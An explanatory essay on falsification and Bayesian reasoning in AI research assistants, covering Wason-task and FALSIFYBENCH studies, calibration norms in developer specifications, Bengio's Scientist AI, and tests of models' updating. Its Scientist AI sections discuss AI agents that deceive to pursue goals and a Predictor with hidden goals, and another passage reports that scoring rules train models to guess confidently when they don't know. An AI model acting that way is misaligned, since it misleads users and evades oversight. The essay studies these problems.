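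Researchers don't know in advance whether their guess is too narrow or too broad, but Klayman and Ha show that they can often estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute it. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the guess picks out a share of the same size. If the guess wrongly includes a share $m$ of all cases, it must also wrongly leave out a share $m$. The chances of a refutation are then

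$$P(\text{refuted} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{m}{p}, \qquad P(\text{refuted} \mid \text{negative test}) = \frac{m}{1-p}.$$

Positive tests are more likely to refute a guess whenever $p$ is below one half. If a disease affects one person in a hundred, and a guess about who has it also picks out one person in a hundred and is right about half of them, then examining someone the guess picks out has a 50% chance of refuting it, compared with about 0.5% for someone else. Scientists mostly study things that are rare in this sense, so a preference for positive tests is often reasonable. It fails in Wason's task because "increasing by two" covers far fewer triples than "increasing".

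### Language models on Wason's task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for language models. The model is given three numbers that obey a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it states a guess, proposes a new triple and is told whether that triple obeys the rule. Each starting triple fits several rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of three. The test set had 16 rules and 80 episodes.

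They counted an episode as a success if the model stated the right rule in any round. This is more lenient than Wason's scoring, since a model could state the right rule, abandon it and still succeed. The study's total of eleven models counts three Qwen3 models twice, once with "thinking" (written reasoning before each answer) and once without.

Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate rose to 78% with a prompt that encouraged refutation. Without such a prompt, every set-up ran more positive tests than negative ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 negative tests per positive test. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of episodes, always with its first guess, before any testing. In the other episodes, it never found the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

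Set-ups that ran relatively more negative tests tended to succeed more often. But switching on thinking raised success while the share of negative tests fell:

| Model | Thinking off: success | Negative tests per positive | Thinking on: success | Negative tests per positive | Thinking on, with opposites prompt: success | Negative tests per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
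| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |

Qwen3-8B succeeded six times as often with thinking on and the extra prompt as it did with thinking off, even though its ratio was the same in both cases. This is most likely because thinking helps a model form better guesses from the answers it gets.

### Prompts and training

Two of the prompts come from psychology research on people. The "opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a feature of an example, build a triple that is opposite in that respect, and check whether it still obeys the rule. The other prompt asks the model to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. A positive test of the MED rule is a negative test of the DAX rule, so the model can refute its guess about DAX while looking for examples that fit its guess about MED.

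In the six set-ups with thinking, the two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the five without thinking, the opposites prompt raised success by about six percentage points, the two-rule prompt lowered it by about six, and neither clearly changed the share of negative tests.

It is unclear how much of the gains with thinking comes from extra negative tests. The opposites prompt also includes guidance on interpreting the result: a feature is probably irrelevant if the rule still holds without it. With this prompt, the success rate of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio of negative to positive tests barely changed. Jhaveri and colleagues also ran an easier version in which three Qwen3 models received a list of the possible rules. In that version, the prompt doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but success rose by only two points for one and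 not at all for the other.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the behaviour permanent. They recorded the tests and reasoning a model produced under the opposites prompt, and trained a model to respond the same way to the ordinary prompt. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own prompted responses, rose from 41% to 64% on rules it hadn't seen in training. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% when trained on the larger model's responses. When trained on its own responses, it reached 35%, a gain that could be due to chance.

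The training also carried over to two other tasks, though unevenly. In one, a machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the model must work out which objects matter and how they combine. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% on this task, while Qwen3-8B, trained on its own responses, hardly changed. In the other, the models had up to five more attempts at competition mathematics problems they had got wrong. Qwen3-8B improved from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while the larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. The mathematics task also tests a different skill. The researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, so it only had to give up that answer, not look for a refutation.

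### Categories instead of numbers

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces numbers with categories of things, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. A game might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". A model that guesses "vertebrates" will get a yes whenever it names fish or frogs. If it names a hammer it will get a no, but its guess predicts that too. To refute the guess, it has to name animals that aren't vertebrates, such as an ant, a spider and a worm.

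Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of its games, and the worst, GPT-5-Nano, in 12%. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models not trained to reason at length. So some models mostly test cases that don't fit their guess, even without a special prompt.

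Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed all 1,200 games statistically, allowing for differences between the language models, because a correlation across twelve models could simply mean that better models do everything better. Relying on positive tests still strongly predicted failure. A second copy of each model judged the examples, sometimes wrongly, but these errors made no clear difference.

They also had GPT-5-Mini label how each guess related to the true rule on every turn. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its guess most often, in 59% of its tests, compared with 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2-Chat refuted its guess in only 50% of its tests but won more games than GPT-OSS-20B, so a model needs to both refute its guesses and replace them with better ones.

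Failed games contained more guesses that only partly overlapped with the correct rule. In 92% of its failed games, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as every word starting with the same letter. Popper's account offers little help with making better guesses, because he left the invention of hypotheses to psychology.

### What these games reward

Negative tests work well in both studies largely because of the rules the researchers chose. Bertolazzi and colleagues say they drew the starting examples from a subcategory of the answer so that negative tests would work best. They compare this to the history of science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of a broader theory. The comparison is fair, but scientists also propose theories that are too broad, and a benchmark built from those would favour positive tests.

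Jhaveri and colleagues used a wider mix of rules and found that the effect of a prompt varied with the rule. The two-rule prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on rules about positive and negative numbers from 40% to 93%, but lowered it on rules about odd and even numbers from 87% to 53%. Each figure is based on only 15 episodes, so the sizes of these changes are rough estimates.

An assistant should therefore look for the test most likely to prove its guess wrong, which won't always be a negative test. If it suspects that a drug slows memory loss only in people over 65, a trial in younger people could show that the guess is too narrow, and a trial in people over 65 with diabetes could show that it is too broad.

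The games are also easier than research in one respect, because the answers a model gets are nearly always correct and it never has to check whether a faulty instrument caused a failed prediction. The success rates are already dated, since Google and OpenAI have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2-Chat with stronger models.

### Proposing that there is no effect

Research assistants also choose which hypotheses to propose, including the hypothesis that there is no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, extracted the puzzle and background from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. They invited the preprints' authors to rate these hypotheses, and 6,749 did.

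Bao and colleagues found that the papers' authors rarely proposed null hypotheses and that every model, including two systems that could search the web, did so even less often. In their summary, they make the stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses. They measured this by running a text classifier on the hypotheses, not from the scientists' ratings.

They blame the models' training data, because journals publish few null results. That is plausible, but the comparison with people isn't quite even. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, so researchers could have framed them after finding no effect. The models were given only the puzzle and its background, and nobody asked them to consider a null hypothesis. A scaffold can supply one automatically, as the POPPER system does for every hypothesis it tests.

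In the ratings, when scientists decided whether they would adopt an idea, its probability of being true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. This is another obstacle for a Popperian assistant, because training it to propose ideas that scientists want to adopt would reward probable hypotheses rather than the bold ones Popper wanted.

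## What would a Bayesian assistant say, and who proposes to build one?

A Bayesian assistant assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises it as evidence arrives, so it can tell a patient what will probably happen, a question on which a Popperian assistant has little to offer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit whose research he directs, propose to build a Bayesian AI system.

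### Updating on the drug trials

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use when comparing two hypotheses. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other cancels $P(E)$ and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

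Take the five trials of the blood-pressure drug, with invented figures. The assistant compares "the drug cuts the yearly decline in memory by a quarter" with "the drug does nothing", and starts with a credence of 0.2 in the first, or odds of 1:4. Each trial has an 80% chance of reporting a benefit if the drug works and a 5% chance if it does nothing. One positive trial therefore multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which takes them to 4:1 and the credence to 0.8. A negative trial multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. After two of each, the odds are

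$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 16^2 \times 0.21^2 \approx 2.8,$$

which is a credence of about 0.74. The fifth trial, which stopped early, changes nothing if it ran out of money, since that could happen just as easily whether or not the drug works. If the organisers stopped it because patients weren't improving, it lowers the odds.

The two failures count for less than the two successes because a drug that works fails one trial in five, while a useless one passes only one in twenty. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If both successes came from one laboratory with a faulty memory test, the second adds almost nothing, so multiplying by 16 twice exaggerates the evidence.

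### Why credences should obey the probability axioms

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms of probability with an argument about betting, in which a credence is the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. If an assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the drug works and 0.5 that it doesn't, someone who trusted both numbers would pay 60p for a ticket on the first claim and 50p for a ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so this person would spend £1.10 to get £1 back, losing 10p whether or not the drug works. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the same person would be willing to sell both tickets for 90p and would then have to pay out £1. The two credences must add up to 1 to rule out a guaranteed loss.

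A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it. Someone is open to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the axioms. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes in credence over time. If someone plans to revise their credences in any way other than by Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows the plan can guarantee a profit with bets placed before and after the evidence comes in.

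An obvious objection is that assistants don't bet, and that people can refuse bets. The philosopher James Joyce replaced the bets with a measure of inaccuracy. It gives a true claim the value 1 and a false claim the value 0, and adds up the squared distances between the credences and these values. Suppose an assistant has credence 0.6 that a drug works and 0.5 that it doesn't. Its inaccuracy is 0.41 if the drug works and 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605. The second pair is closer to the truth in both cases, so there is no reason to hold the first.

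Neither argument shows that a credence is reasonable. An assistant that was 99% sure that the moon is made of cheese, and 1% sure that it isn't, would pass both tests.

### When a credence becomes an assertion

A credence of 0.74 doesn't tell the assistant whether to assert that the drug works, to hedge or to withhold judgement. That depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. With credence $c$, an answer earns on average

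$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero when $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$, and this simplifies to $c > t$. The assistant should answer only when its credence exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 sets it at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9. At 0.74, the assistant should say that the drug works if the penalty is 1, and should say that it doesn't know if the penalty is 3.

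In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this scoring rule to explain why models guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, which amounts to setting $t$ at zero. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess when it doesn't know. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

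Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold and the penalty in each question. Anyone could then check whether a model answers more selectively as the threshold rises, without asking it for a probability. Ideally, they would match the penalty to the real-world harm of a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. The designer of an assistant for medical researchers faces the same difficulty and has to choose a threshold by judgement, because Bayes' rule doesn't supply one.

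### What developers already ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than Claude has, and it considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy a breach of honesty. These norms apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can still brainstorm hypotheses it considers improbable.

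OpenAI comes closer to an assertion rule. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. OpenAI wants the assistant to express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when an error could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the ranking, though the second revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

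The ranking doesn't determine the thresholds without numerical scores. Suppose a confident answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns or loses half a point, and silence scores 0. At credence $c$, a confident answer scores $4c - 3$ on average and a hedged one scores $c - 0.5$. Hedging is better than silence when the credence is above 0.5, and asserting is better than hedging when it is above about 0.83. The assistant with a credence of 0.74 that the drug works should therefore answer that it probably works. Other scores would change both thresholds, and with a large enough penalty for hedged errors, hedging would never be the best choice.

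OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" instead. These phrases sound natural in conversation but lose information, because "I think" could mean a credence of 0.6 or 0.85. A researcher combining several of the assistant's judgements would need the numbers.

Neither company goes as far as asking for Bayesian reasoning, which requires more than calibration. If 30% of candidate drugs succeed, an assistant that gives every drug a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses none of the evidence about individual drugs. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target that its models may not yet meet. Experiments are needed to find out whether models revise their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.

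### The Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal goes much further, since it would build Bayesian inference into the system's training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose this system, the Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. They consider agents dangerous because an agent pursues goals and may deceive people to achieve them. The Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but wouldn't pursue goals.

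The proposed assistant has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* gives each theory $T$ a prior $P(T) \propto 2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $T$ in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the prior, so the theory with the highest posterior is the one that the minimum message length criterion would select.

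Suppose one theory takes 10 bits to state and its rival takes 12. The shorter theory starts with odds of $2^{-10} : 2^{-12}$, or 4:1, in its favour. If the evidence is eight times more probable on the longer theory, the odds become 4:8, or 1:2. The longer theory is now twice as probable as the shorter one, despite its two extra bits.

The inference machine doesn't then adopt the winner. It averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors:

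$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ a possible answer and $D$ the data. If these are the only two theories, and the shorter one gives a new treatment a 90% chance of harming patients and the longer one a 10% chance, the system reports $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.1$, or about 37%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 10%. Bengio and colleagues see this averaging as the main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach, because ordinary training lets a neural network settle on one explanation when others fit the data equally well.

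Nobody can compute this sum exactly because there are too many possible theories. Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to approximate it. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried such methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

### Text as evidence about its authors

A language model trained to imitate text learns what people would write, which isn't always true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by rewriting the training data. They enter measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. Whether the claim is true becomes an unobserved variable, and the system has to estimate its probability as part of explaining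 why the source made the claim.

Suppose a manufacturer has a 0.95 probability of announcing that its drug works if it does, and a 0.80 probability if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the announcement multiplies the odds that the drug works by only about 1.2, while an independent trial with the figures used earlier multiplies them by 16. A system that read both as the statement "the drug works" would have no reason to treat them differently. A Bayesian assistant would also treat scientific consensus as evidence to weigh and not as settled fact.

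The rewriting is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no finished procedure. They also assume that a system that learns to judge truth in areas with many direct measurements will also be able to judge it in areas such as history, where nearly all the data are people's claims. They present this assumption as something to test.

### The 2026 safety argument

The 2026 paper is mainly about whether the trained system, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, could have hidden goals. A second component, the Explainer, can propose statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates their probability. A guardrail blocks answers that seem too dangerous according to the Predictor's estimates of harm.

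The central requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. This rules out both training on users' approval and choosing between versions of the Predictor based on how their deployment turned out. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but its training doesn't favour any answer because of those effects.

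The argument then concerns how common dangerous Predictors are. To cause serious harm in spite of the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger across many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

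$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at every score, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't measure them. One reason to doubt this is that a neural network's errors aren't independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. A single bias, such as a tendency to underestimate slow-acting harms, could produce many matching errors without any plan. The argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the prior or the data, and that the data are informative enough for an accurate Predictor to recognise the relevant dangers.

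LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but it also describes itself as a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. The paper also uses "honest" in a narrow sense, to mean that the Predictor reports what its prior and data support, which can still be wrong.

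### Can a system learn causes without acting?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post criticising the 2025 plan, argues that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone. A correlation, such as the one between violent video games and aggression, fits several causal explanations. A system that never acts would therefore learn only associations, and it would fall behind systems that seek out information for themselves. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an AI agent to do the work.

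The point about causation is right in principle but proves less than the author suggests. Bengio writes that several causal theories can remain possible even after unlimited observations, and gives this as a reason to average over them. The system can also learn from actions it didn't take, because the published results of a randomised trial give causal information to anyone who reads them. One commenter adds that people's causal language is usually accurate, so a system can learn a lot about causes from text. The author replies that such a system would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. This underestimates the plan, in which the system would also propose experiments for people to run.

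The other two criticisms are stronger. An assistant that has to wait for someone else to run each experiment will often be slower than an agent that runs its own, and a laboratory in a hurry may prefer the agent. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Their remedy is the guardrail, backed by laws and treaties, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover this case.

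### Where the priors come from

The oldest objection to Bayesianism is that it needs a prior and gives no guidance on choosing one. Subjective Bayesians, who allow any prior that obeys the axioms, reply that enough evidence makes the differences between priors negligible. Suppose one assistant starts with odds of 1:4 that the drug works and a more sceptical one starts with 1:100. After three positive trials, each of which multiplies the odds by 16, the first has odds of 1,024:1 and the second about 41:1, so both are more than 97% confident. They converge only if neither starts at zero, both agree on the likelihoods, and there is enough evidence. After a single trial, the first would have a credence of 0.8 and the second 0.14.

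The Scientist AI's preference for short theories gives a definite prior, but length depends on the language of description. Some biological theories are shorter in a language with a single word for "gene" than in one where the idea has to be spelled out. In the earlier example, a second language might take 11 bits to state the first theory and 9 to state the second. The starting odds would then be 1:4 instead of 4:1, and the same evidence would move them to 1:32 instead of 1:2. A theorem about description length shows that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the theory is. That number can still exceed the evidence available on an ordinary research question. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

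Bengio also points out that the system could describe a published theory very briefly by citing it, much as a scholar cites an encyclopedia entry. He counts this as an advantage because it gives human theories a higher starting probability than the vast number of untested alternatives. For research, it is also a drawback, because a discarded theory such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, has an encyclopedia entry too, while the correct answer to an open question may not. The evidence would have to make up for the correct answer's lower starting probability.

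### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Bayes' rule redistributes credence among the hypotheses already listed. In 1880, an astronomer puzzled by Mercury's orbit might have given 0.6 to an unseen planet, 0.3 to a flaw in Newton's law and 0.1 to faulty measurements. These add up to 1, which leaves nothing for the curved spacetime of general relativity. No evidence could have raised that theory's probability until someone thought of it.

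The American philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some credence for "something else", meaning theories not yet known. This is sensible, but the Bayesian calculation requires the probability of the evidence if an unknown theory is true, and nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts. An assistant can set aside 0.2 for unknown theories at the start, but it has no principled way to update that figure.

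In theory the Scientist AI avoids the problem, because its prior covers every hypothesis that anyone could write as a computer program, but in practice a neural network has to find the good ones. Bengio calls the good hypotheses it overlooks "missing modes", and considers them the most serious kind of error, because they can make the system confidently wrong. They are also hard to detect, because drawing more hypotheses from the network won't reveal ones that have almost no chance of coming up. He suggests also drawing from a second, more exploratory generator, and making sure the system considers every theory in the human literature. It would then miss only theories that people have missed too. That is somewhat reassuring if the system is used as a guardrail, but a researcher would most like the assistant to find the theories that everyone has missed.

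An assistant can partly avoid the problem by reporting odds instead of probabilities. A theory invented next year may make "the second theory is 67% likely" false, but it will still be true that the evidence is eight times more probable on the second theory than on the first.

### Bold theories and probable ones

Popper objected that scientists want bold theories, while the most probable statements are the cautious ones. Bayesians can answer that a low prior doesn't prevent strong confirmation. If a hypothesis entails the evidence, then $P(E \mid H) = 1$ and Bayes' theorem reduces to $P(H \mid E) = P(H)/P(E)$. If the evidence had a prior probability of 1%, observing it makes the hypothesis a hundred times more probable. A Bayesian assistant can therefore recommend testing a bold hypothesis while declining to assert it.

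A preference for short theories does not solve the problem, even though simple laws are often bold. "Every planet moves in an ellipse" is both shorter and bolder than "every planet except Mercury moves in an ellipse". But the first statement implies the second, so the axioms require the second to be at least as probable, despite its length. An assistant that based its credence in every sentence on the sentence's length would be open to a Dutch book. It can coherently favor short theories only among rivals that exclude one another. The probability of any other statement must be the sum of the probabilities of the theories on which it is true.

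Popper's point still applies to the assertion threshold. A score that rewards only truth suits a question such as "when is this person's birthday?", which fixes how precise the answer must be. On an open question such as "what does this drug do?", an assistant could pass any threshold by answering that the drug has some effect on the body. A designer would also have to reward informative answers, and some philosophers would add a bonus for good explanations.

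### Evidence the assistant already knows

Astronomers had known since 1859 about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, now measured at 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity gives this figure, and physicists have counted it as strong evidence for the theory ever since. The American philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a Bayesian seems unable to agree. The anomaly, $E$, was already known in 1915, so $P(E) = 1$. If $H$ is the theory, then $P(E \mid H) = 1$ too, and Bayes' theorem gives $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$, so evidence that is already certain can't raise the probability of any theory.

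One reply is that physicists learned in 1915 that general relativity implies the 43 arcseconds, and that this discovery raised their credence in the theory. This plausibly describes Einstein's contemporaries, but it requires dropping the usual assumption that a Bayesian already knows every theory's logical consequences. It also doesn't explain why Mercury's orbit still supports relativity for a student who learns the theory and the calculation on the same day.

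Another reply is to ask what the credence would have been without the evidence. This is often unclear for a human scientist, since some of the theories might never have existed without the puzzle of Mercury. It is even harder to answer for a language model, which has trained on the observations, Einstein's result and a century of textbooks that praise it. There was no point in training when the model had learned the theory but not the evidence. The same is true of almost any published finding a user might ask about.

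This can lead to errors in ordinary use. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that the drug works, partly because its training data included a positive trial. A user then pastes in the report of that trial and asks the model to take it into account. If the model multiplies its odds by 16 again, they rise from 4:1 to 64:1 and its credence rises to 0.98, although the report adds no new evidence.

The Scientist AI has an answer in principle, because it starts from a prior that contains no data. One could compute the posterior with and without Mercury's orbit in the dataset and compare the two. Doing this with an existing language model would mean retraining it without that fact or anything written because of it.

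A more practical approach is to ask the model for likelihoods instead of its change in credence. The probability of a 43-arcsecond discrepancy under Newton's theory with the known planets, or under general relativity, depends on what each theory implies, not on whether anyone has seen the data. The assistant can report the ratio of these likelihoods while stating that its own credence already includes the evidence. The ratio can still mislead if someone adjusted a theory to fit the evidence, since the adjustment makes that evidence probable under the theory. General relativity had no adjustable quantity that Einstein could have tuned to Mercury's orbit, which is a large part of why the result impressed physicists.

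## Do language models change their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires?

Language models usually break Bayes' rule when they have to answer immediately. Recent ones follow it closely if they can reason first and run code, at least when someone has supplied the hypotheses and the likelihoods. Models do much worse in open research, where an assistant has to produce both itself.

### Coherence, updating and calibration

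Coherence, correct updating and calibration are separate tests, and a model can pass two of them and fail the third. A model's probabilities are coherent if nobody could use them to make a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair by those probabilities but together guarantee a loss. An update is correct if the probability moves as far as the evidence warrants. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities.

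Suppose that 20% of candidate drugs work and that each drug goes through one trial. As with the blood-pressure drug, passing the trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 16, so 80% of the drugs that pass work. Three imaginary assistants estimate each drug's chance of working:

- One gives every drug a credence of 0.2, both before and after its trial. This is coherent and calibrated, but the assistant never updates.
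- Another starts at 0.6 and multiplies the odds by 16 when a drug passes, which is the correct update. It ends up 96% confident in a group of drugs of which only 80% work.
- The last moves from 0.2 to 0.8 when a drug passes, which is correct and calibrated. But when the user opens a new chat and asks whether the same drug is useless, it answers 0.3, so its two credences add up to 1.1.

### Forecasts from separate chats

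Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested both coherence and updating at the University of Oxford. For coherence, they took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public collection, and built 30 sets of questions whose answers logic connects. There were ten sets of each kind:

- **An event and its negation.** The two probabilities must add up to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would.
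- **A series of thresholds.** A stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.
- **Two wordings of one question.** Gemini gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

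When each question had its own chat, the three models tested failed more than half the sets of related questions in almost every category. When the related questions came in one chat, Gemini failed 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model from 2026, failed one of the 30.

The failure rate across chats probably overstates how inconsistent the models are. Their answers were partly random, so a model might say 30% one time and 35% the next, and Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a failure. Some of the paired questions also aren't exact opposites. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But neither problem easily explains a 35% chance that China blockades Taiwan alongside an 88% chance that it doesn't. The failure rate within one chat may understate the inconsistency, since a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only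 has to subtract it from 100%. A researcher who returns to a question in a new chat a week later doesn't have the earlier answer to work from. Filbry and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI scientist keep an explicit record of its credences between chats.

### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues tested updating by comparing models with an exact Bayesian calculation in two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can say exactly how probable a "yes" to "Does it swim?" is for each animal, so the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates of these likelihoods. The game therefore tests whether a model's credences follow from its own likelihoods, not whether those likelihoods are right.

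ProteinWorld is a game about invented proteins, so models can't rely on biology they have memorised. Each of its five worlds has eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives a prior and is told how probable each result is for each kind of protein. It then picks an experiment, sees the result and states its new credences.

A smaller example has four proteins, each with a prior of 0.25. An experiment measures a made-up quantity and returns −1.47. The quantity averages −0.78 with a variance of 0.43 in Xylocorein, and 0.94 with a variance of 0.81 in Nebulase. At −1.47, the bell curves for these two proteins have heights of 0.354 and 0.012, and the curves for the other two are close to zero. The result is therefore about 29 times more probable for Xylocorein than for Nebulase, which gives posteriors of 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and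 0.357, which ranks the two proteins correctly but implies a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 29. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer.

Filbry and colleagues measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the correct posterior for hypothesis $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's. It is zero when the two agree, and it becomes very large when the model all but rules out a hypothesis that the evidence leaves open. Gemma's answer without reasoning has a divergence of about 0.32.

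They also measured how much bad updating reduced the model's accuracy. They had a Bayesian program play the same games, choosing the experiments it calculated would be most informative on average, and compared its final credence in the true answer with the model's.

| Models | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| From 2024: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 | Close to random guessing on ProteinWorld; more than 30 percentage points behind the Bayesian program in both games | No reasoning mode |
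| From 2026: Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.6 35B | Often picked the likeliest protein but gave it the wrong probability; also more than 30 points behind | Divergence close to zero on ProteinWorld; Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program |

Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, though less. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for about ten questions. The 30-point gap combines losses from choosing poor experiments and from misreading the results of good ones.

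### When there is no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the proteins' properties depend on one another in such complicated ways that no formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program generates many random examples of each protein and averages how probable they make the observed result. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out unprompted that it needed such a simulation. The table shows its credences after two experiments in one small example:

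| Protein | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
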